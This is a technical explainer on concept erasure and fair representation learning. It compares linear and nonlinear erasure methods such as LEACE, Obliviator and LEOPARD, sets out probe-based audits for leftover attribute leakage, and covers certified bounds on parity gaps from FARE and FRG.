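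The chest X-rays provide one pair of label and attribute. To see how the results depend on the strength of the association between label and attribute, He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with base-rate gaps from 0 to 68 points. In one pair, smiling was the label and high cheekbones was the attribute to hide. The embeddings came from four general-purpose image encoders, including CLIP.

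After LEACE, probes given the label still recovered the hidden attribute with average AUCs of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the encoder. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, a linear probe given the label reached an AUC of only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The two kinds of hiding do conflict, but on CelebA this conflict explains only a small part of the leakage that remains after LEACE.

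The effect on accuracy also depended on the strength of the association. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where the base-rate gap averaged 23 points, LEACE lowered the AUC of linear models by 0.031 to 0.039 through comparisons between groups. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. In the third with the weakest associations, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, TC-LEACE's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

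He and colleagues also show how to estimate this part of the performance loss from LEACE before editing the embeddings, using only the base rates and how well a linear model separates the labels within each group. On CelebA, the estimate was off by about 0.003 in AUC on average. On the chest X-rays, the estimated loss was 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128.

### Auditing within each label

The released X-ray embeddings would have passed two common audits. One trains a linear probe on the edited embeddings and checks that its AUC is 0.5. If the audit uses the same data that LEACE was fitted on, the AUC is 0.5 by construction, so it doesn't show whether the edit works on new patients. The other checks that a probe predicts the tube no better than the diagnosis alone does. After LEACE, the probe's AUC was 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, but the embeddings still revealed the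 tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

The second audit fails because it mostly compares patients with different diagnoses. Only about 20% of the pairs of one patient with a tube and one without share a diagnosis. The overall AUC can therefore suggest little leakage even when a probe detects tubes well among patients with the same diagnosis. It also makes TC-LEACE look leakier than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), although the two leak about equally within each diagnosis.

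A better audit works as follows:

1. Train the probes on people whose data played no part in fitting the edit, and test them on a third set of people.
2. Give the probes the true label, and calculate the AUC for the attribute separately among people with each label.
3. Include a neural network as well as a linear probe.
4. Report the AUC available from the label alone. A probe that exceeds it proves that the embedding reveals more than the label does, but a probe that falls short doesn't prove the opposite.
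5. Count the people in each combination of label and attribute. Each test set of X-rays had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, so the AUC for patients without pneumothorax is uncertain.

It is worth checking whether the attribute can be predicted from the embedding and the label together, even if the label and attribute are unrelated. Suppose both are independent fair coin tosses and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone can't be used to predict the attribute better than chance, but anyone who also knows the label can work it out exactly.

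### Choosing between the two targets

The two targets are linear versions of the fairness standards discussed earlier. After LEACE, every linear score has the same average in both groups, which corresponds to demographic parity. After TC-LEACE, the group averages match among people with the same label, which corresponds to equalized odds. The two targets conflict for the same reason that no useful prediction can satisfy both standards when base rates differ. Both guarantees cover average scores on the fitting data, not acceptance rates, so a team still has to measure its decisions.

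The choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE depends on whether the labels are reliable, as does the choice between the standards themselves. TC-LEACE preserves whatever the label reveals about the group. If a bank's labels record decades of biased refusals, that includes the resulting difference between the groups, so LEACE is the better choice. If the labels are reliable, LEACE can suppress real differences. He and colleagues suggest that erasing race or sex from medical embeddings does this when the disease is more common in one group.

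TC-LEACE also protects against leakage for only one label, so an organization that doesn't know what recipients will predict would have to use LEACE instead.

For a single task with reliable labels, the base-rate gap indicates whether the choice of edit matters. With a gap of 77 points, a linear model's AUC was 0.134 higher with TC-LEACE. For Adult, where the gap between men and women is 20 points, the CelebA results suggest a difference of about 0.02.

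## Removing an attribute so that nonlinear classifiers cannot find it

Suppose each embedding is a point in the plane. Group A's points lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and group B's on a circle of radius 2, with each group spread evenly around its circle. Both groups have their mean at the origin, so the embeddings already satisfy linear guardedness and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But a classifier that computes z₁² + z₂² gets 1 for every point in group A and 4 for every point in group B.

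Nonlinear guardedness means that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. This requires the whole distribution of the embeddings to be the same in every group, which was the original requirement of Zemel and colleagues. In the example, replacing each point with its angle achieves this and removes only the group information. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so nobody can find structure like the example's rings by looking at them.

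### Why erasing in a kernel space is not enough

Giving the linear edit more features may not fix this. If we add z₁² + z₂² as a third coordinate, its group means differ (1 and 4), so LEACE sets it to a constant. But a classifier can still recompute it from the first two coordinates, which remain in the data.

Kernels make it possible to do the same with infinitely many features. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) erased gender information from GloVe embeddings linearly in a kernel's feature space, then trained a network to reproduce the effect in the original embeddings. When the probe used the same kernel with the same settings, its average accuracy fell from over 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. A probe using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% no matter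 which of the seven kernels they had used for erasure.

### The most that can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what any perfect eraser can keep:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | S)

The left side is the information that the edited embedding Z retains about the original X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the group S is known. The paper assumes a finite set of possible embeddings, each of which occurs in only one group.

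Suppose there are four equally common embeddings, two in each group. Identifying one of them takes two bits, and the group accounts for one, so erasing the group leaves at most one bit. An eraser reaches this limit by pairing each embedding in group A with a different one in group B and giving each pair its own code.

Pairing works because the two groups' distributions match after relabeling. If group A's two embeddings were equally common while group B's occurred 90% and 10% of the time, an eraser could still hide the group, but only by randomizing the codes it gives some embeddings, which would lose additional information.

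On synthetic data, LEACE and INLP kept a lot of information but still revealed group membership. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid group membership but squeezed the embeddings into a small region and lost much of the other information. The paper's own method reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. But it requires knowing or estimating those distributions, which is hard in high dimensions.

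### How Obliviator works

Obliviator, the method that Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) present in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trains a new encoder for finished embeddings. It relies on HSIC, the same dependence measure that FairSplit penalizes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a small network that turns the current embeddings Xᵢ into Z, by minimizing

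   HSIC(Z, S) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Y)

The first term removes dependence on the sensitive attribute. The others preserve dependence on the current embeddings, the original embeddings X and the target label Y. Without target labels, the last term drops out.
2. Realign the result by finding, among functions of Z that have the same average in every group, those that correlate most strongly with Xᵢ, X and Y. This is an eigenvalue problem. The outputs of these functions become the next round's embeddings.
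3. Repeat both steps with a new network until probes do no better than always guessing the largest group.

The terms for X and Xᵢ help even when Y is available, because HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence and training tends to discard the weak ones. A pattern that is useful for the task may look weak when measured against Y but stronger against X. The realignment step then makes the surviving patterns easier for the next network to find.

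Repetition also matters, as Akbari and colleagues found when they trained a single network with the same loss and no realignment. The probes' accuracy fell at first, then leveled off and oscillated above chance, even when the network had four hidden layers. With that larger network, neural-network probes did no better than chance, but a support vector machine still identified gender about 80% of the time. After a realignment step, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the gender information had been present before that step.

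### How completely it erases

Akbari and colleagues tested embeddings from four language models: BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. On Bias in Bios, they hid gender and predicted profession. On two sets of tweets, they hid race, inferred from dialect, and predicted either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines as probes and reported the highest accuracy any probe achieved.

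With BERT fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method left the probe 12 points above chance on mentions, 13 on sentiment and 14 on Bias in Bios. With BERT frozen and no target labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance in every case. This is strong evidence of erasure but not proof, because training only lowers an estimate of HSIC from a sample. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee optimal nonlinear erasure.

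### What the cost depends on

Target labels helped most on the tweets, where they let Obliviator hide race with very little loss of accuracy on mentions or sentiment. They helped less on Bias in Bios with frozen BERT. Akbari and colleagues suggest this is because telling 28 professions apart already uses much of the information in the embeddings, so the terms for X and Xᵢ preserve much of it even without labels. Fine-tuning helps similarly, by making the task information more prominent before erasure begins.

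At the same level of leakage, Llama and DeepSeek kept more accuracy than BERT and GPT-2, which performed about equally well. With target labels, DeepSeek lost only a little accuracy by the time erasure was complete. Akbari and colleagues attribute these differences to more capable models keeping gender and profession more separate. That is plausible, but Llama and DeepSeek also have much longer embeddings (2,048 and 4,096 numbers, against 768), and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

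Erasing race reduced sentiment accuracy much more when the samples were skewed. The researchers varied the share of happy tweets in African American English, reversed the proportions among sad tweets, and ran Obliviator without sentiment labels. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and once the probe's accuracy on race had fallen to 55%. The last column applies Zhao and Gordon's base-rate limit to data with the same skew and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets.

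| Happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Base-rate gap | Highest accuracy at full parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 69.6 | 20 | 90 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 62.8 | 40 | 80 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 57.8 | 60 | 70 |

In the middle two rows, the limit is higher than the accuracy before erasure, so it doesn't require any loss, yet accuracy fell by 6 and 11 points. This is probably because happy language predicts race in these samples, so an eraser fitted without specifying which information to protect removes much of the sentiment along with the race. A team whose sample is more skewed than the population it will serve should rebalance the data before fitting the eraser.

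### Density matching

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that edits embeddings linearly but chooses the edit with a nonlinear criterion. LEOPARD projects the embeddings onto r dimensions and trains the projection to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups, so that their whole distributions match and not only their means. LEOPARD works better after a version of LEACE has removed the difference in means.

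An orthogonal projection preserves distances within the dimensions it keeps, and no one can undo it. But the method works only if all the information about the attribute lies in a linear subspace that can be deleted. In the two-ring example, the rest of the information lies in that subspace too. On any line through the origin, group A's points range from −1 to 1 and group B's from −2 to 2, so the projection must delete both dimensions to make the distributions match, which also removes the angle.

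On Bias in Bios with frozen BERT, LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions and reduced a probe's accuracy on gender to 55.9%, where chance is 53.5%. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. KRaM hid gender about as well, but accuracy on profession was only 51.4%. On the tweets, LEOPARD was worse than KRaM at hiding race (57.2% accuracy against 53.7%) and at preserving sentiment (70.2% against 73.9%). Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's worse results on the tweets to the limits of a linear projection when an attribute is encoded nonlinearly.

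The number of dimensions is easy to adjust. The suggested approach is to set a maximum acceptable leakage and keep as many dimensions as that limit allows. If fairness is the only goal, a mild setting may be enough. With 250 dimensions, accuracy in predicting profession was 70.1%, and the combined gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell from 15.6 to 10.6 points.

### The autoencoder eraser

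Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler design. An encoder turns the embedding x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the person's group s:

loss = ‖x − decoder(z, s)‖² + λ × HSIC(Z, S)

As in the variational fair autoencoder, the decoder receives the group directly, so the encoder only has to store everything else. In the two-ring example, the ideal code is the angle, and the group supplies the radius. Simai and colleagues contribute a theorem about what this mechanism achieves, and don't present the mechanism itself as new.

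The theorem assumes that each embedding is determined by the group and some other content U, that both can be recovered from the embedding, and that U is independent of the group. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of S, then Z keeps all the information in U, and no other representation that is independent of the group and computed from the embedding alone can keep more. The proof uses the identity

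I(X; Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S)

which holds when Z is a function of X and independent of S. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so the code reaches the limit in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*.

Either condition may fail after training. When the researchers passed a language model's internal states through a trained encoder and decoder without changing the attribute, the reconstruction errors were large enough to ruin the text the model generated. The assumption about U also fails on the Bias in Bios dataset, where profession correlates with gender. In a simulation, the researchers gradually increased the dependence of one of three content variables on the attribute. As the dependence grew, the code lost more of that variable but kept the other two almost intact, and the probe's accuracy stayed at chance throughout.

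The method still did better than Obliviator on Bias in Bios, without using target labels. The ranges for Obliviator in this table cover its versions with and without target labels. All figures are approximate percentages.

| Embeddings | Probe's accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
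| DeepSeek | 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
| Llama | 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

On mentions, the autoencoder matched Obliviator with target labels, and on sentiment it did better at low leakage. It was also faster. For BERT on Bias in Bios, it took about 9 minutes, while 15 rounds of Obliviator took about 25.

The figures are somewhat optimistic because Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method. But the lead on BERT is at least 13 points, so the choice of run is unlikely to explain it. The table also relies on neural-network probes, the kind that failed to detect the remaining gender information in Akbari's single-network test.

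### Whether the cost comes from the model or the world

Akbari and colleagues conclude from the DeepSeek results that the loss of accuracy reflects the dependencies a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". The biographies were the same for every model, so a link between gender and profession in the data can't explain a difference in accuracy loss between models.

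Such a link does force some loss of accuracy, however. Zhao and Gordon's argument extends to many professions if we take the absolute difference between men's and women's shares in each profession, add these up, and halve the total. By this measure, Saillenfest and Lemberger found that an ordinary classifier's predicted professions differed between men and women by 28.5 points. If the recorded professions differ by about as much, the error rates for men and women must sum to at least that much under full independence. Since 46% of the people in the data are women, accuracy could then be at most about 87%.

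Ordinary classifiers on BERT embeddings are about 80% accurate, so this limit doesn't force them to lose any accuracy. Obliviator's drop to between 56% and 61% must come mostly from how BERT mixes the two signals and how the method separates them. The autoencoder kept 74% on the same model's embeddings, so the choice of eraser matters. Akbari's inference is reasonable for today's embeddings but will become less so as models improve. A model that predicted every profession correctly would have to lose about 13 points, however well it separated gender from everything else.

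### When nonlinear erasure is worth its price

Nonlinear erasure is easiest to justify when a team releases embeddings to people who might try to recover the attribute, because an ordinary neural network can usually recover it after a linear edit. Accuracy may drop only slightly if the attribute and the task are weakly related, as with the balanced sample of tweets, where sentiment accuracy fell by less than a point.

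A linear edit is often the better choice for a team that keeps the embeddings and controls the classifier. On Bias in Bios, LEACE lowered accuracy by about one point after the profession classifier was refitted, whereas the autoencoder lowered it by roughly six. Nonlinear erasure may also be no better than linear erasure at reducing stereotyped associations between words. Ravfogel and colleagues found that erasing gender with any of their kernels, including the linear one, roughly halved the bias score on a standard association test.

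Fairer decisions are a less clear-cut reason to use nonlinear erasure. Obliviator reduced the combined gap in true-positive rates on Bias in Bios from 15.7 to 4.6 points with BERT, while LEACE left most of the gap after refitting. But a team could also try adjusting the decisions directly, and Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

Obliviator and the autoencoder replace the embeddings with new codes, so every model that used the old embeddings must be retrained, whereas a linear edit can leave existing models usable. All three nonlinear methods also try to make the attribute independent of the representation across the whole population, so they face the same conflict as LEACE on the chest X-rays. If the codes contain no information about the tube across all patients but still predict pneumothorax, they must contain some information about the tube among patients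 with the same diagnosis.

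## Testing what the debiased representation still reveals

Anyone who receives a debiased representation can apply models to it that were not used to train the debiasing method. An audit therefore trains new probes on the finished representation.

### How to run the audit

1. Freeze the encoder or eraser. Find people whose data played no part in fitting it, and divide them into one set for training the probes and another for testing them.
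2. Probe every vector that will leave the organization. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examined vectors exported from language models that summarize health records. Adversarial training made patients' recorded gender harder to recover from the vector it targeted, but a pooled vector from the same model, which it did not target, still gave gender away almost completely.
3. Rescale each number in the representation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* found that some adversarially trained representations passed a probe only because nobody had done this. Suppose one number is 0.501 for everyone in group A and 0.499 for everyone in group B, and the groups are the same size. A neural network may learn very little from such a small difference, but after rescaling the two values are 1 and −1.
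4. Train several kinds of probe, such as logistic regression, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, an ensemble of decision trees and neural networks of different depths. In *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to the part of an image embedding that carries the attribute, probes with more hidden layers recovered more.
5. Choose the best probe using part of the probe-training set, then score it once on the test set. Picking the highest of ten test scores would exaggerate the leakage.
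6. Report that score next to the score for guessing. With balanced accuracy, which averages the share of each group that the probe identifies correctly, guessing between two groups gives 50%, whatever the sizes of the groups.

If the attribute is associated with the target label, the audit should also test the people with each label separately, as with the chest tubes.

### What a pass shows

A probe's guesses can serve as a decision rule, just like those of LAFTR's adversary, so its score translates directly into a possible harm:

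parity gap of the probe used as a decision rule = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A probe that beats guessing on enough test data therefore proves that the representation still reveals group membership, but failing to beat guessing proves much less, because a better probe might succeed. With 500 people from each group in the test set, the margin of error on balanced accuracy is about 3 points, or 6 points of parity gap, so the audit could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

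### Adversaries that declared success too early

The best-known case of a debiased representation failing an audit comes from Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, while training an adversary to predict the writer's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing was right half the time. During training the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, as it would if the encoder had removed the attribute. They then froze each encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary.

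| Task | Attribute to hide | Probe's accuracy, no adversary | Probe's accuracy, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race, but very little about gender or age. On the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0% and the new probe scored 56.0% on the same tweets.

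The probe had no advantage in size or data. It probably did better than the adversary because it was trained on a fixed encoder, whereas the adversary was trained against one that changed at every step. Elazar and Goldberg found that probes also recovered the attributes from the encoder's training tweets, which ruled out the explanation that the encoder had hidden the attributes in those tweets but failed to generalize. The tweets that most consistently revealed the writer's race tended to contain rarer words, which appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they revealed.

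The researchers trained these probes on the same tweets as the encoder. When they used 166,000 new tweets instead, the probes' accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. An audit that reuses the encoder's training data can therefore understate the leakage, which is the reason for the first step of the procedure.

Using five adversaries at once helped only a little, lowering the probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the sentiment task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, enlarging the single adversary raised leakage from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

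*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that a plain logistic regression could still recover considerable information about attributes that adversarial training was supposed to suppress. According to the paper, this is especially likely when the adversary has limited capacity or the attribute is correlated with the target.

### Word embeddings that kept their neighbors

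In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) audited two sets of debiased word embeddings. One came from the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the other was GN-GloVe, whose training pushes gender information into the last number of each embedding so that users can drop that number. Both had done well on the usual measure of bias, the size of a word's component along the gender direction, but the methods were built to reduce that same quantity.

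The researchers left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and took the 500 remaining words that leaned most male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most female. They used a clustering algorithm to sort these words' embeddings into two groups by distance, without gender labels. They also trained a support vector machine on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

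| | Clusters that match gender, before | After | Classifier's accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi's method | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Debiasing changed how close each word was to "he" and "she" but barely changed how close the words were to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier that learned to mark down résumés containing one of these words would probably mark down résumés containing the others too.

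The test used the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the figures are higher than they would be for typical words. Some of the clustering also reflects what the words mean. "Breastfeeding" was among the most female-biased words, and an embedding that no longer placed it near related words would be worse. The experiment shows convincingly that the methods hid gender information instead of removing it, but it doesn't establish how much they should have removed.

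A newer method, SFID, edits the embeddings of models that handle both images and text by replacing the numbers that carry the most information about an attribute. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) replaced 100 of the 512 numbers in embeddings of face photographs and trained logistic regressions to predict race, gender and age. The regressions' accuracy fell by less than 1%, because the information was also spread across the other 412 numbers.

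### Eight methods, searched automatically

Most papers test their representations with a few probes of the researchers' choosing. Cerrato and colleagues instead used AutoML, software that searches for the best combination of preprocessing, model type and settings. They applied it to eight debiasing methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, records from a bank's marketing campaign, and census records from Alaska and from Hawaii. They picked those two states because AutoML predicted race from the raw data there much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

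For each method and dataset, the pipeline did the following on 15 random splits of the data:

1. Try 100 random settings and keep the ones that predict the target label best, with no weight on fairness.
2. Retrain the model with fairness weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
3. Take the representation from the second-to-last layer.
4. Run AutoML on it to predict the sensitive attribute, and score the result on held-out people.

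This took 225,000 model fits and a further 110,000 fits by AutoML.

The methods were about equally good when judged by their decisions, which became fairer as the fairness weight rose. Their representations differed much more in how well they hid the attribute. At high fairness weights, four methods hid it well enough that AutoML's predictions of it were close to guessing. Two of these methods, the variational fair autoencoder and a relative of it, add random noise to the representation. The third, BinaryMI, turns each number into a random 0 or 1, and the fourth is a version of BinaryMI that uses coarse rounding instead of the random draw.

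The other four methods were an adversarial network, a network trained with an MMD penalty, a method built from invertible networks, and Zemel's prototypes. They compute exact, unrounded representations, and AutoML recovered the attribute from these much better than guessing at many or all fairness weights. On COMPAS, the adversarial network had the best trade-off between accuracy and fair decisions of all eight methods, but its representation revealed race.

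The result for prototypes depends on the implementation. The researchers used a public one that outputs each person's shares of the prototypes. If it had drawn a single prototype at random instead, the method would have been one of the noisy ones.

The methods differ in more than randomness and rounding, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate their effects. Choosing the settings for accuracy alone may also have hurt the adversarial network, which needs careful tuning to hide anything. The closest comparison, between the two versions of BinaryMI, suggests that rounding is enough without noise.

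### Why an exact network keeps the information

Cerrato and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. Suppose every layer of a network is one-to-one, which means that different inputs always produce different outputs. Then at every layer

I(Z; S) = I(X; S)

so the representation Z contains exactly as much information about the group S as the original data X. The proof writes the left side as H(Z) − H(Z | S), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the group is known. A one-to-one layer only renames the values, and renaming changes neither quantity. Put differently, anyone who can run the layer backwards can recover the original data and predict the group from that.

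For example, a network might assign 0.9 to group A and 0.1 to group B before training, and 0.5001 and 0.4999 afterward. The smaller difference would be harder for a probe to use, but the values still distinguish the groups perfectly.

There are three ways out:

- ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero. Inputs of −1 and −3 then give the same output, and whatever distinguished them is lost.
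- Rounding to two decimals turns both 0.5001 and 0.4999 into 0.50.
- Random noise makes the groups' values overlap. If the network adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the two values above, no classifier can have a parity gap of more than about 0.08 percentage points.

Even if a network can lose information, training may not remove the right information. When the researchers gave the adversarial network ReLU activations, AutoML still recovered the attribute about equally well at every fairness weight. Training toward this goal is also difficult because, if the data take finitely many values, the information that an exact network retains can change only in jumps. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so it can't guide training.

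The theorem does not apply to every network layer. Smooth activation functions such as tanh are one-to-one, but a layer also multiplies its inputs by weights, which can map different inputs to the same output. For example, a layer that computes tanh(x₁ + x₂) gives the same output for (1, 2) and (2, 1). Training seldom produces weights that cancel so exactly, so the theorem is still a useful guide in practice. It also does not limit how hard the information can be to find. A one-to-one function can scramble data as thoroughly as encryption does, so near-chance results such as Obliviator's are compatible with the theorem.

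### Fair decisions from a leaky representation

A model can make fair-looking decisions because it predicts badly. In the earlier equalized-odds example, a model with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% had a parity gap of 14 points. With the same base rates, a poor model with rates of 55% and 45% would have a gap of 2 points, even if both models used the same representation. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this is how some methods achieve fair decisions without hiding the attribute. A recipient who trains a better classifier on the same representation would restore the gap.

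FairSplit shows how much a model's decisions and its representation can differ in fairness. Shkabrii and colleagues trained probes to predict sex from the input to each method's classifier, which for FairSplit is the fair part. These are some of the results for Adult, with the probes scored by balanced accuracy.

| Method | Parity gap | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.4 | 71.7% | 79.1% |
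| AdvDebias | 6.1 | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| MMD-B-Fair | 3.7 | 68.9% | 79.3% |
| DRAlign | 0.7 | 72.1% | 79.7% |
| FairSplit | 1.0 | 60.5% | 78.5% |

FairSplit makes sex much harder for a linear probe to recover, but the neural network still recovers it almost as well as it does after ordinary training. By the formula above, a score of 78.5% means someone could build a rule on the fair part with a parity gap of 57 points. AdvDebias cuts the parity gap by two thirds but makes sex easier for a linear probe to recover.

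The results on images are similar. When the researchers trained FairSplit on top of CLIP embeddings, linear probes scored between 50% and 64% on the fair part, and neural networks between 89% and 97%. In the CelebA model that predicts "attractive", even a linear probe reached 88.2%, compared with 85.7% for the embedding from ordinary training. FairSplit did better on COMPAS, where a neural network picked the correct one of four groups 35.2% of the time, compared with 48.5% after ordinary training and 25% for guessing.

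Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that FairSplit reduces dependence on the attribute but does not remove it. This leakage may be acceptable to an organization that uses only FairSplit's own classifier, but it means the fair part can't be released as a representation that hides sex.

### Certificates

One can try to prove a limit on leakage instead of looking for it with ever stronger probes. Such a limit, called a certificate, bounds the parity gap of every classifier that uses only the representation, at a stated level of confidence. Madras and colleagues showed that the best possible adversary's score is such a limit, but nobody can find that adversary when the representation comes from an ordinary network. This is because almost every person has a different representation, so there is no way to count how common each one is in each group.

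*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) solves this by allowing the encoder only a limited number of different outputs, called cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation, so the best adversary simply guesses, for each cell, the group whose members are more likely to fall in it.

FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features. Each question is the one that minimizes

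(1 − γ) × mixing of labels + γ × (0.5 − mixing of groups)

averaged over the resulting cells, where mixing is 2p(1 − p) for a share p. It is 0.5 when a cell is evenly split and 0 when everyone in it is alike. The tree therefore looks for cells in which people have the same label but come from both groups, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. In one tree with six cells, a cell held everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

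### A certificate worked out by hand

Suppose the encoder has three cells and the two groups are equally large in the population. The auditor takes 10,000 people whose data was not used to build the tree.

| Cell | Group A | Group B | Larger group's share | Upper limit on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 60.0% | 62.4% |

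If these counts matched the population exactly, the worst rule would accept cell 1 and reject cell 3. It would accept 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 10 points, and no other rule could do worse. The rest of the procedure allows for sampling error:

1. For each cell, calculate an upper confidence limit on each group's share and keep the larger one. The last column does this with Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions, so that all three limits hold together with 96% confidence.
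2. Average the limits over a second set of held-out people. If 45%, 30% and 25% of them fall into the three cells, the average is 57.1%.
3. Add a margin because the cell sizes are also estimates. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, gives 0.2 points for another 10,000 people.
4. The result, 57.3%, is an upper limit on the best adversary's balanced accuracy. The certificate is 2 × 57.3 − 100 = 14.6 points.

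With at least 95% confidence, no classifier built on these three cells has a parity gap above 14.6 points, however complex it is and whatever its owner intends. With a hundred times as many people, this bound would fall to about 10.5 points. If the groups differ in size, FARE first estimates their sizes from the training data and weights the shares accordingly. For equal opportunity, it applies the same procedure only to people with a positive label.

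Jovanović and colleagues tested a certificate, an upper bound on the parity gap, on patient records with age as the sensitive attribute. Their own classifier had a gap of 26.2 points, and the certified bound was 39.1. They trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the bound. Some classifiers trained only for accuracy were more unfair than the original one, so testing only that one would have understated how unfair a classifier could be.

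### What a certificate costs

Fewer cells make a certificate tighter, but they also discard more information. With γ = 0.85, Jovanović and colleagues measured the following.

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 80.0% | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 80.3% | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 4.9 | 19.1 |

Going from 8 cells to 50 raised accuracy by half a point and the certificate by almost 8 points. Part of the increase in the certificate is extra sampling error, because each cell holds fewer people. The rest may be real, since more cells give a hostile user more information to exploit.

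Even with the fairness setting relaxed, FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of a network trained on the raw data. It lost more accuracy when the researchers used the representation for five other medical predictions. With measured parity gaps of at most 20 points, FARE was 0.5 to 5.6 points less accurate than the best method without a certificate. Its certificates, which guarantee an upper limit on the gap, ranged from 48 to 73 points, and a limit as high as 73 points is of very little use.

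### Choosing the limit in advance

With FARE, a team finds out the certificate after building the encoder. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the team choose a maximum parity gap ε and an acceptable risk of failure δ first. Their method, FRG, works as follows:

1. Set aside 10% of the training data.
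2. On the other 90%, train a variational autoencoder under the constraint that its predicted worst-case gap stays below ε.
3. Freeze the encoder and train an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute.
4. Run the adversary on the data set aside and calculate an upper confidence limit on its parity gap.
5. Return the encoder if this limit is at most ε. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the adversary predicts "group A" for 53% of group A and 47% of group B, among 2,000 people from each. The measured gap is 6 points, and the upper limit is about 8.6 points with δ = 10%. The encoder passes if ε is 10 points and fails if it is 8.

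Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on Adult, Californian census data and patient records, training each on 20 random samples. FRG stayed within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Several other methods, including LAFTR, met the limit on validation data but often broke it on test data. FARE also kept to the limit, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and its predictions tended to be less accurate than FRG's when ε was small. Twenty runs are not many for checking a 10% risk, because a method that failed 20% of the time would still have about one chance in five of failing no more than twice.

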